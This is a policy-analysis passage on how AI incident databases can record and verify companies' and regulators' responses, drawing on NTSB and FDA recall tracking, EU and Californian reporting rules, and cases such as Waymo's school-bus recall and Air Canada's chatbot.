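The entry "xAI lawsuit" could refer to at least three cases from 2026. xAI was a defendant in Amsterdam and the claimant in Minnesota. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports that in July the company also sued a man who had used Grok to generate sexualised images of adults and children. There the developer was the enforcer, and if it sued to discourage other users from misusing Grok, the suit was also an attempt at mitigation by a risk owner, so enforcement does not always come from someone else.

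An enforcement entry is of little use unless it records who acted, against whom, at what stage, and what the court or authority ordered. If there is no order yet, the entry can list what the claimant wants, as long as it is marked as a request.

| Who acted | Against whom | Stage and date | Ordered or requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Rite Aid | Final order by consent, 5 March 2024 | Ordered: five-year ban, deletion, controls and reports; no payment |
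| Offlimits | xAI and X | Interim judgment, 26 March 2026 | Ordered: no undressing of Dutch residents without consent; daily payments for disobedience |
| Eight US states | OpenAI | Suit filed, October 2026 | Requested: penalties and safeguards |
| xAI | Minnesota | Court declined to suspend the law, 4 September 2026; later reported blocked | Requested: a halt to enforcement of the law |

Each "ordered" entry can then go under one or more of five headings: avoidance, mitigation, compensation, punishment and evidence of compliance. The two requests should stay unsorted until a court grants them or the parties settle.

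## Can a reported response be verified?

A company that treats a risk can check later whether the treatment worked, and ISO 31000 calls for this in a clause on monitoring and review. According to CERM Academy, which trains risk managers, the purpose is to assure and improve the quality and effectiveness of the risk management process, including its outcomes. The checks are needed because, according to the standard, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

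The retailer's head of customer service can count the chatbot's wrong answers in the months before and after the filter was added. A newspaper reader has only the retailer's statement and perhaps one customer's complaint. After Waymo's repeated trouble with school buses, Koopman asked in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* how anyone outside such a company can be confident that "it's fixed" means the problem is actually fixed.

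### Four levels of verification

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | Someone has said they will act | Waymo's permanent remedy for cars that could drive into floodwater |
| Reported as done | The actor says it has acted | Waymo's school-bus update, which it says reached all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025 |
| Confirmed by an outsider | Someone independent has established that the action took place | The removal of Microsoft's chatbot Tay from Twitter, which any user could see |
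| Shown to reduce harm | Evidence links the action to less frequent or less severe harm | Face-analysis software that researchers tested again after its makers updated it (only a partial example) |

One response can include actions at different levels. When NHTSA (2026) acknowledged Waymo's flood recall, the permanent remedy was still under development, so it was only "promised". Waymo had meanwhile tightened its limits on driving in bad weather, and all the affected cars had received that interim update by 20 April, so the interim limits were "reported as done".

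The best-known example near the top level began in 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. For darker-skinned women, Microsoft's software was wrong 20.8 per cent of the time and IBM's 34.7 per cent. After both companies released new versions, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs in 2019. Microsoft's error rate had fallen to 1.5 per cent and IBM's to 17.0 per cent. Amazon's software, tested for the first time, was wrong for 31 per cent of darker-skinned women, so general progress in the field probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. But the second test measured errors on a fixed set of portraits, and nobody counted how many fewer people the software harmed.

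The levels cover both whether an action happened and whether it helped. A company may have evidence that an action helped before any outsider has checked that it happened. For example, Waymo told NHTSA that it released the school-bus update only after "successful validation". Because that was Waymo's own test, the update stays at "reported as done", with a note that Waymo says it tested the software.

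An outsider's check can also show that a company's claim is wrong. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo told Austin's school district on 17 November that it had fixed the problem, but the violations continued. Cameras mounted on the buses recorded them, so the evidence was independent of Waymo (Education Week, 2026). A record therefore needs a way to show that a check contradicted the company, as well as how far a response has been confirmed.

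Even then, the two sides may be counting different things. In its recall report of 10 December, Waymo listed 12 citations related to a specific fault, the last on 14 November. A change in how the software predicted other road users' behaviour had led it to determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on.

A later violation could have a different cause. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) describes an incident in which a Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The update could have worked as designed and still not have prevented this violation, which was just as dangerous for the children crossing the road.

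### Evidence for each class

| Response | What could confirm that it happened | What could show that it reduced harm |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | The product is gone, or an inspector finds the system switched off | Fewer injuries or losses, after allowing for whatever people use instead |
| Mitigate | Release notes, an inspection, or a test of the new version | The same test on both versions, or harm per use before and after |
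| Transfer | The policy or contract, or proof that the other party paid | Not applicable, unless the contract also led to a precaution |
| Accept | A dated internal decision by someone with authority | Not applicable |
| Enforcement | The court's or regulator's published order | Evidence that the company obeyed and that harm then fell |

Many AI systems work out of public view, so even a withdrawal is not always visible. A bank could stop using a model to screen loan applications without its customers noticing. An employee, an auditor or a regulator would have to confirm the withdrawal.

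Insurance policies and internal decisions to accept a risk seldom become public, so most "transfer" and "accept" entries will stay at "reported as done", if they are reported at all. Denials pose a separate problem, because checking one requires finding out whether the accusation was true.

An outsider who can use the system can test a mitigation, but if the errors are rare, the test must be very large. The retailer's chatbot makes one harmful error in 1,000 conversations, and its filter is supposed to halve that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the conventional 5 per cent significance level, a tester would need about 47,000 conversations with the filter and as many without it. Each set is nearly a year of the retailer's traffic, and somebody would have to check every answer.

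A test aimed at the known failure needs far fewer questions. If the chatbot gets 5 per cent of difficult refund questions wrong and the filter halves that, about 900 questions per version are enough to detect the change. But the tester still needs the old version for comparison, and a company usually replaces it when it releases the new one. Unless someone tested the chatbot before the update, an outsider can measure how often it fails now but not how much it has improved.

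### The labels of the US transport safety board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has followed up its own advice since 1967. After investigating an accident, it sends recommendations to whoever can best act on them, such as a manufacturer or another agency, and then tracks each one until it is closed. That usually takes several years, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. The definitions in NTSB's *Status Explanation* can be matched roughly to the four levels:

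| NTSB status | What it means | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Open: Await Response | The NTSB has issued the recommendation and is waiting for a reply | None |
| Open: Response Received | The recipient has replied, but the board has not approved its staff's evaluation | None yet |
| Open: Acceptable Response, or Acceptable Alternate Response | The recipient plans to comply, or to meet the objective another way | Promised |
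| Open: Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the board wants it to reconsider | Refused or overdue |
| Closed: Acceptable Action, Acceptable Alternate Action, or Exceeds Recommended Action | The recipient's reply indicates that it has completed suitable action | Reported as done, then judged by an outsider |
| Closed: Unacceptable Action | The recipient still disagrees and the board sees no use in further discussion, or the recipient missed the time limits | Refused or overdue |
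| Closed: Unacceptable Action/No Response Received | The recipient never replied | None |
| Closed: Reconsidered | The recipient persuaded the board that the action was unsuitable, or had already complied | Not needed |
| Closed: No Longer Applicable, or Superseded | Events or a newer recommendation have overtaken this one | None |

Some further labels record whether the recipient's action was acceptable before a newer recommendation replaced the old one.

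"Open: Acceptable Response" would suit many corporate statements about AI, because it means that a company's plan is suitable but not yet carried out. "Closed: Reconsidered" avoids faulting a recipient that had good reason to refuse.

None of the labels requires evidence that accidents have fallen. In April 2026 the board closed three recommendations that followed the 2022 crash of a seaplane near Mutiny Bay, Washington, which killed all ten people aboard. A missing lock ring had allowed part of the tail's control system to come apart. The manufacturer changed its maintenance manual to make the ring a single-use part and warned operators about unapproved seals. The board could read the new manual and judge whether it dealt with the fault. Accident statistics would have been little help, because crashes of this kind are so rare that even years without one would be weak evidence that the fix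 worked.

The NTSB has no power to order changes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reports that this lack of regulatory authority, along with the agency's insulation from politics, has made companies more willing to take part in its investigations. Participants also get access to information about the accident. Some recipients of NTSB recommendations must respond by law, including PHMSA, the federal agency for pipelines and hazardous materials, which lists its open recommendations publicly. The US Chemical Safety Board uses similar labels with a firmer deadline. The board says that a recipient that hasn't replied within 270 days receives an "unacceptable" status, and that an acceptable plan must include a written timetable.

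In 2025 the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, counting each recipient separately. The board's persistence may have prompted some of the acceptable responses, but the totals don't show how many recipients would have acted anyway. The NTSB intends to issue recommendations from its investigation of Waymo and school buses, so it may soon rate an AI company's response in the same way.

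### Checking a medical-device recall

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees recalls of medical devices, which can mean removing a device or correcting it where it is. The manufacturer tells its customers what to do, then normally runs "effectiveness checks" by phone, letter or visit to ask whether each customer received the notice, followed it, and passed the device on to anyone else. An email read receipt does not count as a check, because it doesn't confirm that the customer acted on the notice (FDA's *Medical Device Recalls and Reports of Corrections and Removals*).

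The checks come in five levels. The manufacturer contacts every customer at Level A, a smaller share above 10 per cent at Level B, 10 per cent at Level C, 2 per cent at Level D and none at Level E, according to the FDA regulation reproduced by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

The FDA may then run its own audit checks on some recalls. It lists a recall as "completed" on the manufacturer's word, and as "terminated" once it has concluded that the manufacturer made all reasonable efforts. These two statuses correspond closely to "reported as done" and "confirmed by an outsider".

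*Medical Device Recalls* (2025), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, shows how difficult it is to keep verifying responses. Manufacturers began 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and 1,408 had been terminated by the time of the review. The FDA aims to terminate a recall within three months of completion, but 74 per cent took longer. For the most dangerous class of defect, the average was 263 working days. Officials said they often skip in-person audit checks and reviews of manufacturers' progress reports because they don't have enough staff. A hiring freeze then stopped them from filling three new posts.

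The FDA can issue a public warning, seek an injunction, or order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm. It has ordered only four device recalls since it gained that power in 1990, the last in 1992, because manufacturers almost always act first. But it cannot make a manufacturer follow its advice on how to run a voluntary recall.

An effectiveness check measures whether a correction reached the device, but not whether patients are safer as a result. In 2022, after reports that a silicone breathing tube could block patients' airways, its manufacturer sent customers updated advice on what to do. In July 2024, after 77 complaints since March 2020, it told them to stop using the tubes and remove them. Even a perfect result in an effectiveness check of the 2022 notice would have shown only that hospitals had received the advice.

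With AI systems, delivering a repair is often the easier part. Waymo owns every car in its school-bus recall and could update them all over the air, so the FDA's method of checking with customers would have found nothing wrong. That method is more useful when customers run their own copies of a model and have to install the repair themselves. It would work badly for a model that anyone can download, because the developer has no list of people to contact.

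### What AI reporting rules require

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, with shorter deadlines for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule protects the old version of the system, which a tester would need for comparison.

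The article doesn't explicitly require the provider to prove that its correction worked, although the provider's separate duty to monitor products after sale could reveal that it didn't. In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template. The draft guidance lists timely corrective measures among the purposes of reporting, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). A final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, 2025).

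Article 73 was also due to take effect on that date, but it is unclear whom it binds at present. The proposed postponement of the high-risk rules became law in July 2026. It delays most duties in Chapter III of the Act to December 2027 or August 2028, but does not delay other chapters (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026)). Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its date did not move. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, and until they apply, a provider could plausibly argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

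Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures under Article 55, a separate duty that the European Commission left out of its draft guidance on Article 73. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Under its Commitment 9, a developer states what it has done or intends to do in response to an incident, sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission issued a matching template on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025)). Of the AI rules discussed here, Commitment 9 is the closest to the NTSB's practice of tracking a response until it is closed, although signing the code is voluntary.

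Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to report critical safety incidents. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to ask how the developer responded. Developers may amend a report later but don't have to. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

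All these reports go to officials, which is a drawback for someone maintaining a public database. California exempts them from its public records law. From 2027 the state will publish annual summaries, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so readers won't be able to match it to a named company's promise. The public record may therefore still list a repair as done after an official has learned that it failed.

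### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American fields, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare, to see what could be applied to AI. They treat the report as only the first step, after which an organisation still has to investigate and analyse the incident, introduce a safety measure, and monitor it. They conclude that this cycle is immature in AI, and that researchers have not agreed on how to investigate an incident or evaluate a safety measure.

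Wei and Heim also found a conflict between learning from incidents and holding companies responsible. People report more candidly when they don't expect punishment. NASA's confidential aviation reporting system, run on behalf of the regulator, removes names from reports and has received more than two million since 1975. But nobody can use a report without names to check whether a particular company kept its word. Wei and Heim suggest that the two aims may need separate systems. The aviation model also doesn't always work in other industries. When NASA ran a similar scheme for railways, only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

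Vague rules make follow-up harder. When NHTSA was unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers gave misleading answers or denied that a problem affected safety. One later issued a voluntary recall for the same problems NHTSA had identified. Asking for "actions taken" after an AI incident leaves similar room for evasion, and asking which version changed, on what date and for which users leaves less.

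Regulators can ask companies such questions directly. After Austin's school district complained about Waymo, Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, had developed a fix, and would file a recall. Unlike a journalist, NHTSA can compel an answer. In the flood case, NHTSA also told Waymo to file an amended report describing the missing remedy, as the agency's regulations require.

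Wei and Heim cite one estimate that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general were associated with 10.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints of identity theft, possibly because the prospect of reporting led companies to take more care. That is encouraging for AI reporting laws, but a data breach is easier to define than most AI incidents. The study did not weigh the costs of reporting systems against their benefits. It also warns that companies may keep fewer records if they expect claimants to use them in court.

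### Should a record leave out unverified responses?

Someone could reasonably object that a database should list only responses that an outsider has confirmed. A company can make a promise with almost no effort, and a reader who sees "new safeguards" beside an incident may assume the problem is solved. If databases print every announcement, they give companies free publicity and fill up with claims that nobody will check.

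This rule would favor visible responses. It would keep product withdrawals in the data but exclude most repairs, insurance payments and internal decisions. Someone comparing the classes would then conclude that companies mainly respond to incidents by withdrawing products, even though the rule had produced that pattern.

A promise is also evidence that the company knew of the problem by a certain date, and it gives others a claim to test. In December 2025 Waymo said it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service around schools (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). If a database left out that claim because nobody had verified it, its readers could not tell that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after a reported repair.

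The objection holds for promises that nobody revisits, so each one needs a label, a date and a later check. Suppose a database adds 300 responses a year, and an editor checks each one after three months and again after a year, spending 20 minutes each time. The checks would take 200 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work. A small non-profit might have time to check only the most serious cases. For the rest, the label "promised in March 2026, not checked since" is still accurate, and the next researcher can use it to see where to start.

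## Sorting real responses with the four classes

### Standards for a classification

A good classification divides things by a single principle, gives each thing one place and leaves nothing out. Two people who sort the same material should mostly agree, and the result should be useful. Sorting books by language can meet these standards fairly easily, but sorting them into "French", "short" and "expensive" can't, because a short French novel belongs in two classes and a long, cheap German one in none.

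*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) includes two of these standards, no overlap and full coverage, in its definition of a taxonomy. A taxonomy has one or more dimensions, each with at least two possible values, and every object has exactly one value in each dimension. By this definition, the four risk treatments would be a taxonomy with one dimension and four values. Each object classified has to be a single action, because one incident can lead to several treatments.

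Nickerson and colleagues also recommend choosing one general feature, which they call the meta-characteristic, before naming any classes. The choice depends on who will use the taxonomy. A taxonomy of computers should start from speed and memory if it is for customers who care about processing power, and from features such as the user interface if it is for customers who care about what they can do with the machine.

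The four treatments suit a reader who wants to know what a firm has done about its own exposure. They suit someone who studies harm, and wants to know whether the next customer is safer, less well because they sort responses by three different principles. "Avoid" and "mitigate" describe what happens to the danger, "transfer" describes who bears the loss, and "accept" describes a decision inside the firm. This is why the retailer's notice about refund rules could be both a mitigation and a transfer.

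Nickerson and colleagues say a useful taxonomy is concise, detailed enough to tell objects apart, comprehensive, open to additions and explanatory. The four classes do best on conciseness. The five qualities are necessary but may not be sufficient. The only sufficient test they offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they recognise is circular.

Their list omits agreement between coders, which a database with many editors depends on. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues draw on seven years of work on such a database. They conclude that better definitions, examples and procedures can reduce the differences between coders but not remove them, partly because coders have different cultural and personal experiences.

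### Ten kinds of action

Xiao and colleagues recorded 1,707 occurrences of their ten actions in 1,060 incidents. They did not sort the actions by risk treatment, so the classes in this table are new judgements that others might make differently. An action gets a class if it normally changes the risk of another incident or determines who will pay for one.

| Action | Occurrences | Share of 1,707 | Class |
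|---|---|---|---|
| Content removal or product recall | 121 | 7% | Mitigate, sometimes avoid |
| AI design changes | 112 | 7% | Mitigate |
| Discontinuation | 47 | 3% | Avoid |
| Law or policy change | 79 | 5% | Mitigate, if it affects the system's use |
| Repercussions, such as fines | 114 | 7% | None, unless a ban or other duty comes with them |
| Compensation | 65 | 4% | None |
| Perpetrators' communication | 541 | 32% | None |
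| Investigation of harm | 357 | 21% | None |
| Initiation of lawsuits | 176 | 10% | None |
| Public outcry | 95 | 6% | None |

Removals, design changes and discontinuations make up 280 of the occurrences (16 per cent). Including changes in law and policy raises the total to 359 (21 per cent). Statements, investigations, lawsuits and outcry account for 1,169 (68 per cent). None of the ten actions fits under "transfer" or "accept", both of which usually happen in private.

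These are shares of actions, so one incident can count several times. Xiao and colleagues give the example of TikTok's handling of children's data in the Netherlands. The Dutch data protection authority investigated, a consumer organisation filed a claim for €1.5 billion, and the authority fined the company €750,000 for not providing a privacy notice in Dutch. TikTok then added a Dutch notice and tightened its safety settings for teenagers. Of these actions, only TikTok's own changes treated the risk, but the incident still led to a treatment.

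The share of incidents with a treatment could therefore be higher than 16 per cent. The number with a removal, design change or discontinuation is between 121 (11 per cent), if these responses overlapped as much as possible, and 280 (26 per cent), if no incident had more than one.

Several of the class assignments are debatable. Deleting one harmful video, for example, may do nothing to prevent the next. The law and policy category includes a South Korean ban on possessing or viewing sexually exploitative deepfakes. It also includes a decision by Synthesia, an AI video company, to let only verified business customers create content and to ban topics such as politics. Synthesia's decision is clearly a mitigation by a risk owner, while the South Korean law is a government's response to a wider problem.

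The next table shows how much such choices matter. Each row after the first adds something to the row above.

| What counts as a treatment | Occurrences | Share of 1,707 |
|---|---|---|
| Design changes and discontinuations only | 159 | 9% |
| Content removals and product recalls as well | 280 | 16% |
| Policy changes in which AI companies took part | 309 | 18% |
| All other law and policy changes | 359 | 21% |
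| Every fine, ban, prosecution and dismissal | 473 | 28% |
| Compensation, counted as transfer | 538 | 32% |

Even the most generous coding choice leaves about two-thirds of the actions without a class. The 541 statements are the largest source of uncertainty because some of them include a promise of repair. If a quarter did, and a coder counted each promise as planned mitigation, the share of actions classed as treatments would rise by 8 percentage points.

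### Nine subcategories from the news

Popchanovska and colleagues added nine subcategories to the MIT taxonomy because guidance documents had left out much of what newspapers reported. These additions are a harder test for the four classes than the original 23 subcategories, which came from documents about reducing risk.

| New subcategory | Some of its examples | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Incident investigation | Root cause analysis, internal reviews | None, until somebody acts on the findings |
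| Training and supportive measures | Staff training, media literacy, counselling for victims | Mitigate for training; none for counselling, unless it is available for future incidents |
| System and feature restrictions | Taking a model offline, removing a feature | Avoid or mitigate, depending on what remains |
| Usage and access limitations | Halting deployment in a country, restricting use to low-risk sectors | Avoid where use has ended, mitigate where it continues with limits |
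| Court and law enforcement interventions | Lawsuits, injunctions, settlements | None for a lawsuit; an order depends on its terms |
| Regulatory policy and legal mandates | Investigations, fines, reporting duties | None for an investigation; a mandate depends on its terms |
| Financial, economic and compensation remedies | Compensation, taxes, sanctions, licensing fees | Mostly none |
| Market access and commercial restrictions | Delisting a product, voluntary limits on sales | Avoid for a complete halt, mitigate for a limit |
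| Denial and defensive actions | Rejecting responsibility, refusing to remove content | None |

No subcategory fits entirely within one class, so a researcher converting this dataset to the four treatments would have to reread the articles instead of matching labels. The conversion would also lose the distinction between a lawsuit and a denial, because both would go under "none".

Licensing shows how much the class depends on whose risk the coder has in mind. An AI developer that starts paying publishers for the articles it trains on mitigates its legal risk, because it is less likely to face a copyright claim. For the publishers, the fee is income from articles they may previously have supplied for nothing. Neither description concerns the risk that the model will give a reader false information.

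### Air Canada's chatbot

One well-documented case shows what happens when people use different sources to classify the same incident. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for a partial refund. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

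The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes what the airline did. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline also offered Moffatt a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt says they did not accept.

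At the tribunal, Air Canada denied liability for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. It also relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but didn't supply a copy. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and on 14 February 2024 ordered it to pay C$812.02.

The best-known part of the case is the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal introduced this argument with the words "in effect", so it is the tribunal's reading of the airline's position. A coder should not record it as a quotation from Air Canada.

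Other accounts of the case differ. Xiao and colleagues mention that the airline acknowledged the problem and promised an update. Popchanovska and colleagues report that it "fully suspended" the chatbot. Their source is Belanger's article in the technology magazine Ars Technica, *Air Canada must honor refund policy invented by airline's chatbot*. Belanger wrote only that the chatbot appeared to be disabled, after she found no chatbot support on the airline's website. Air Canada did not answer when she asked whether the chatbot was still in use.

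It is also unclear whether this was an AI incident. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* cites an airline spokesperson who said Air Canada had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available, and concludes that the chatbot was not driven by AI. But older chatbots can use other forms of machine learning, and Belanger notes that in 2023 the airline's chief information officer had described the chatbot as an AI "experiment". The tribunal heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked.

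With only one field for the response, a coder could defend any of the four classes:

- **Mitigate**, because the airline said it would update the chatbot.
- **Avoid**, because the chatbot seems to have disappeared from the website.
- **Transfer**, because the airline relied on contract terms that, if they applied, would have left the cost with the passenger.
- **Accept**, if the airline never made the update. lmodel's *RiskResponseEnum*, an unofficial version of NIST's framework for computers, defines accepting as "Acknowledging the risk and taking no further action". The representative had acknowledged the error, although nothing in the decision shows that anyone with authority had decided to keep the risk.

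All four leave out the denial of liability, the coupon and the tribunal's order. A record with separate fields can include them, with one row for each action:

| Date | Actor | Action | Effect on the risk of wrong answers | Who bears the loss | Verification status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2023 | Airline representative | Admitted the error and said the airline could update the chatbot | Less likely, if the airline made the update | Moffatt, and any other passenger who relied on the chatbot | Promised |
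| Unknown | Air Canada | Offered a C$200 coupon | None | Moffatt, who says they did not accept it | Offer described in the decision |
| During the tribunal case | Air Canada | Denied liability and relied on its tariff | None | Moffatt, if the tribunal had agreed | Confirmed by the decision, which rejected both arguments |
| 14 February 2024 | Tribunal | Ordered payment of C$812.02 | None directly | Air Canada, once it pays | Order confirmed; the airline said it would comply |
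| February 2024 | Probably Air Canada | Chatbot no longer visible on the website | No more wrong answers from it, if withdrawn | Passengers, for errors in whatever replaced it | Absence seen by a reporter; withdrawal not confirmed |

The table shows that Air Canada's response was more complicated than repairing its chatbot or withdrawing it. About a year passed between the airline promising to update the chatbot and apparently removing it. The tribunal's decision doesn't show whether the airline made the update in that time.

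Popchanovska and colleagues give the refund as US$482, but this covers only the damages of C$650.88. Interest and tribunal fees bring the total to about US$600. The tribunal also made two addition errors of C$10 each, and its figures for the fares and taxes imply damages of C$670.88. It is therefore better to record the loss and the amount ordered separately.

### Reasons to keep the four classes

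Despite these problems, the four classes have practical advantages. Many companies already use them in their risk registers, and NIST's AI framework gives the same options. A company could copy "mitigate" from a public database entry on another firm's incident into its own register without translating it. lmodel already has a single field with the four options as its permitted values, so the programming would be easy.

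Four classes are also quick to learn. A volunteer editor with ten minutes per incident may apply four familiar classes more consistently than 32 subcategories, although nobody appears to have tested this on AI incidents.

The best reason to use the four classes is probably that they make a company state what risk it is keeping. In February 2023, Air Canada admitted its chatbot's error in an email to one passenger, without having to say how it would treat the risk. If it had been required to choose a class, a manager who chose "mitigate" would have had to describe the update to the chatbot and give a date. Without an update, someone would have had to withdraw the chatbot ("avoid"), find somebody else to pay for its errors ("transfer"), or put their name to "accept".

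This advantage depends on the company filling in the form. An outsider who classifies the case from a newspaper report can't make a manager decide anything, and may mistake the company's silence for a decision to accept the risk.

A large remainder is informative only if the form separates actions that are not treatments from cases where nobody acted and cases where the response is unknown. A defender of the classes could then argue that people who rely on the database ought to know if most recorded responses change nobody's risk.

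### Three designs for a response field

The simplest design adds a fifth class, "none", to the four. If law and policy changes count as mitigation, 1,348 of the 1,707 actions (79 per cent) in the data from Xiao and colleagues would fall under "none". Every action would have a class, but "none" would include responses as different as a €5 apology voucher, a wrongful death lawsuit and a street protest.

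Another option is to add denial and enforcement as classes. Lawsuits, penalties and investigations by regulators would move about 510 actions (30 per cent) out of "none". The number of denials is unknown, because the data count them together with apologies and other statements. The share of all actions left under "none" would be between 17 per cent, if every statement were a denial, and 49 per cent, if none were.

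The longer list also creates an overlap. The FTC's ban on facial recognition at Rite Aid is both enforcement, because a regulator imposed it, and avoidance, because the company may not use the technology. A coder who has to choose one class can record either who acted or what the action did, but not both. A rule such as "enforcement takes priority" would make coders more consistent, but anyone who searched for "avoid" would miss the ban.

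Separate fields remove the conflict. The Rite Aid entry would list the FTC as the actor, a five-year ban as the action, a stopped activity as the effect, and shoppers as the people who bear the risk. The fifth field, verification status, would note that the order is public, which doesn't establish whether Rite Aid has complied.

| Standard | Four classes plus "none" | With denial and enforcement added | Separate fields |
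|---|---|---|---|
| One principle of division | No | No, and it adds the actor as another principle | Yes, within each field |
| No overlap | Some, mainly between mitigate and transfer | More, mainly between enforcement and the treatments | Little, if each action has its own entry |
| Full coverage | Yes, but most actions are "none" | Yes, with a smaller remainder | Yes, if every field allows "unknown" |
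| Agreement between coders | Untested on AI incidents | Untested | Tested on a similar record, with five incidents |
| Usefulness | For risk managers | For risk managers and some researchers | For most users, at a higher cost |

A program can still work out the four classes from the separate fields, for example by showing "avoid" wherever the effect is a stopped activity. A database could therefore show risk managers the familiar words and keep the details for everyone else. The fields can't be worked out from the classes, because the word "mitigate" doesn't identify the actor or the verification status.

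The main objection to separate fields is the work they require. Coding the 1,707 actions in five fields would take 8,535 entries instead of 1,707, or about 142 hours instead of 28 at one minute per entry. More fields also give coders more chances to disagree. If two coders agree on each field 90 per cent of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all five fields for only 59 per cent of actions. Most questions need only one or two fields, however, and the coders would agree on both fields for 81 per cent of actions.

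In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues designed a record for security incidents in which somebody attacks an AI system, and asked 12 experts what it should contain. The record's fields include how the system was being used at the time of the incident, the safeguards already in place and the harm.

Three of the authors then coded the same five incidents and measured their agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels the coders share divided by the number of different labels that any of them used. If one coder enters "avoid" and "mitigate" and another enters "mitigate" and "transfer", they share one label out of three, and the index is 0.33. The average was 0.71, which the authors describe as good agreement. When ChatGPT did the coding, its agreement with the humans was only about 0.55.

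The result is encouraging but limited. It covers only five incidents, the coders had helped to design the record, and the index does not correct for chance agreement. The record also describes attacks, not what companies did afterwards. The coders disagreed most about the type of harm, and two of them had much less background in that subject than the third. A field for the effect on risk would need similar judgement, so it would probably also need detailed guidelines.

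Early users told Bieringer and colleagues that the record was bureaucratic because it called for information that the person reporting did not have or that a company would not want to share. The researchers suggest using only some of the fields where necessary. For responses, the actor, the action and the date could be compulsory, since a news report normally includes them. The other fields could start as "unknown" and be updated when better evidence appears.

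The AI Incident Database already has a method for handling such uncertainty. In the failure taxonomy that Paeth and colleagues describe, coders mark each entry as "known" or "potential", copy the relevant passage from the source and explain their reasoning. Later editors can upgrade or downgrade the entry. Coders using this method would mark the withdrawal of Air Canada's chatbot as "potential". Quoting Belanger's article beside the entry might have prevented "appears to be disabled" from becoming "fully suspended".

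### Two working models

The FDA already collects responses in a structured form. Manufacturers report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices on Form 3500A, which has checkboxes for the type of remedial action they have started: recall, repair, replace, relabeling, notification, inspection, patient monitoring, modification or adjustment, and "other". They can tick more than one. A manufacturer that has separately reported a correction or removal to the FDA gives the number of that report, so a reader can connect the injury to the later recall.

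All these boxes describe actions, which are easier to observe than effects. A manufacturer knows whether it has relabelled a device, even if it doesn't know whether the new label prevents injuries. Under the four risk treatments, most of the boxes would be labelled "mitigate", so replacing a faulty part and sending a warning letter would fall into the same class.

An equivalent list for AI might include withdrawing a system, disabling a feature, restricting who can use it, retraining the model, adding a filter, returning to an earlier version, warning users and paying compensation. The FDA's list does not include denials or lawsuits because it covers only remedial actions by the manufacturer. A public database also records many other actors, so its list would have to include both.

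The Data Privacy Vocabulary, a set of terms that software can read, has a risk extension that is a useful model for describing a response's effect on risk. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, publishes the vocabulary. Anyone can join a community group, and the groups' publications are not official W3C standards.

The extension has separate terms for halting the source of a risk, removing the source, reducing the likelihood of harm, reducing its severity and sharing the risk. These terms restore most of the distinctions that the four classes lose by merging ISO's seven options. The wider vocabulary also has terms for the risk that remains and for whoever an impact affects, so a record can name whoever bears the risk separately from the company that chose the treatment.

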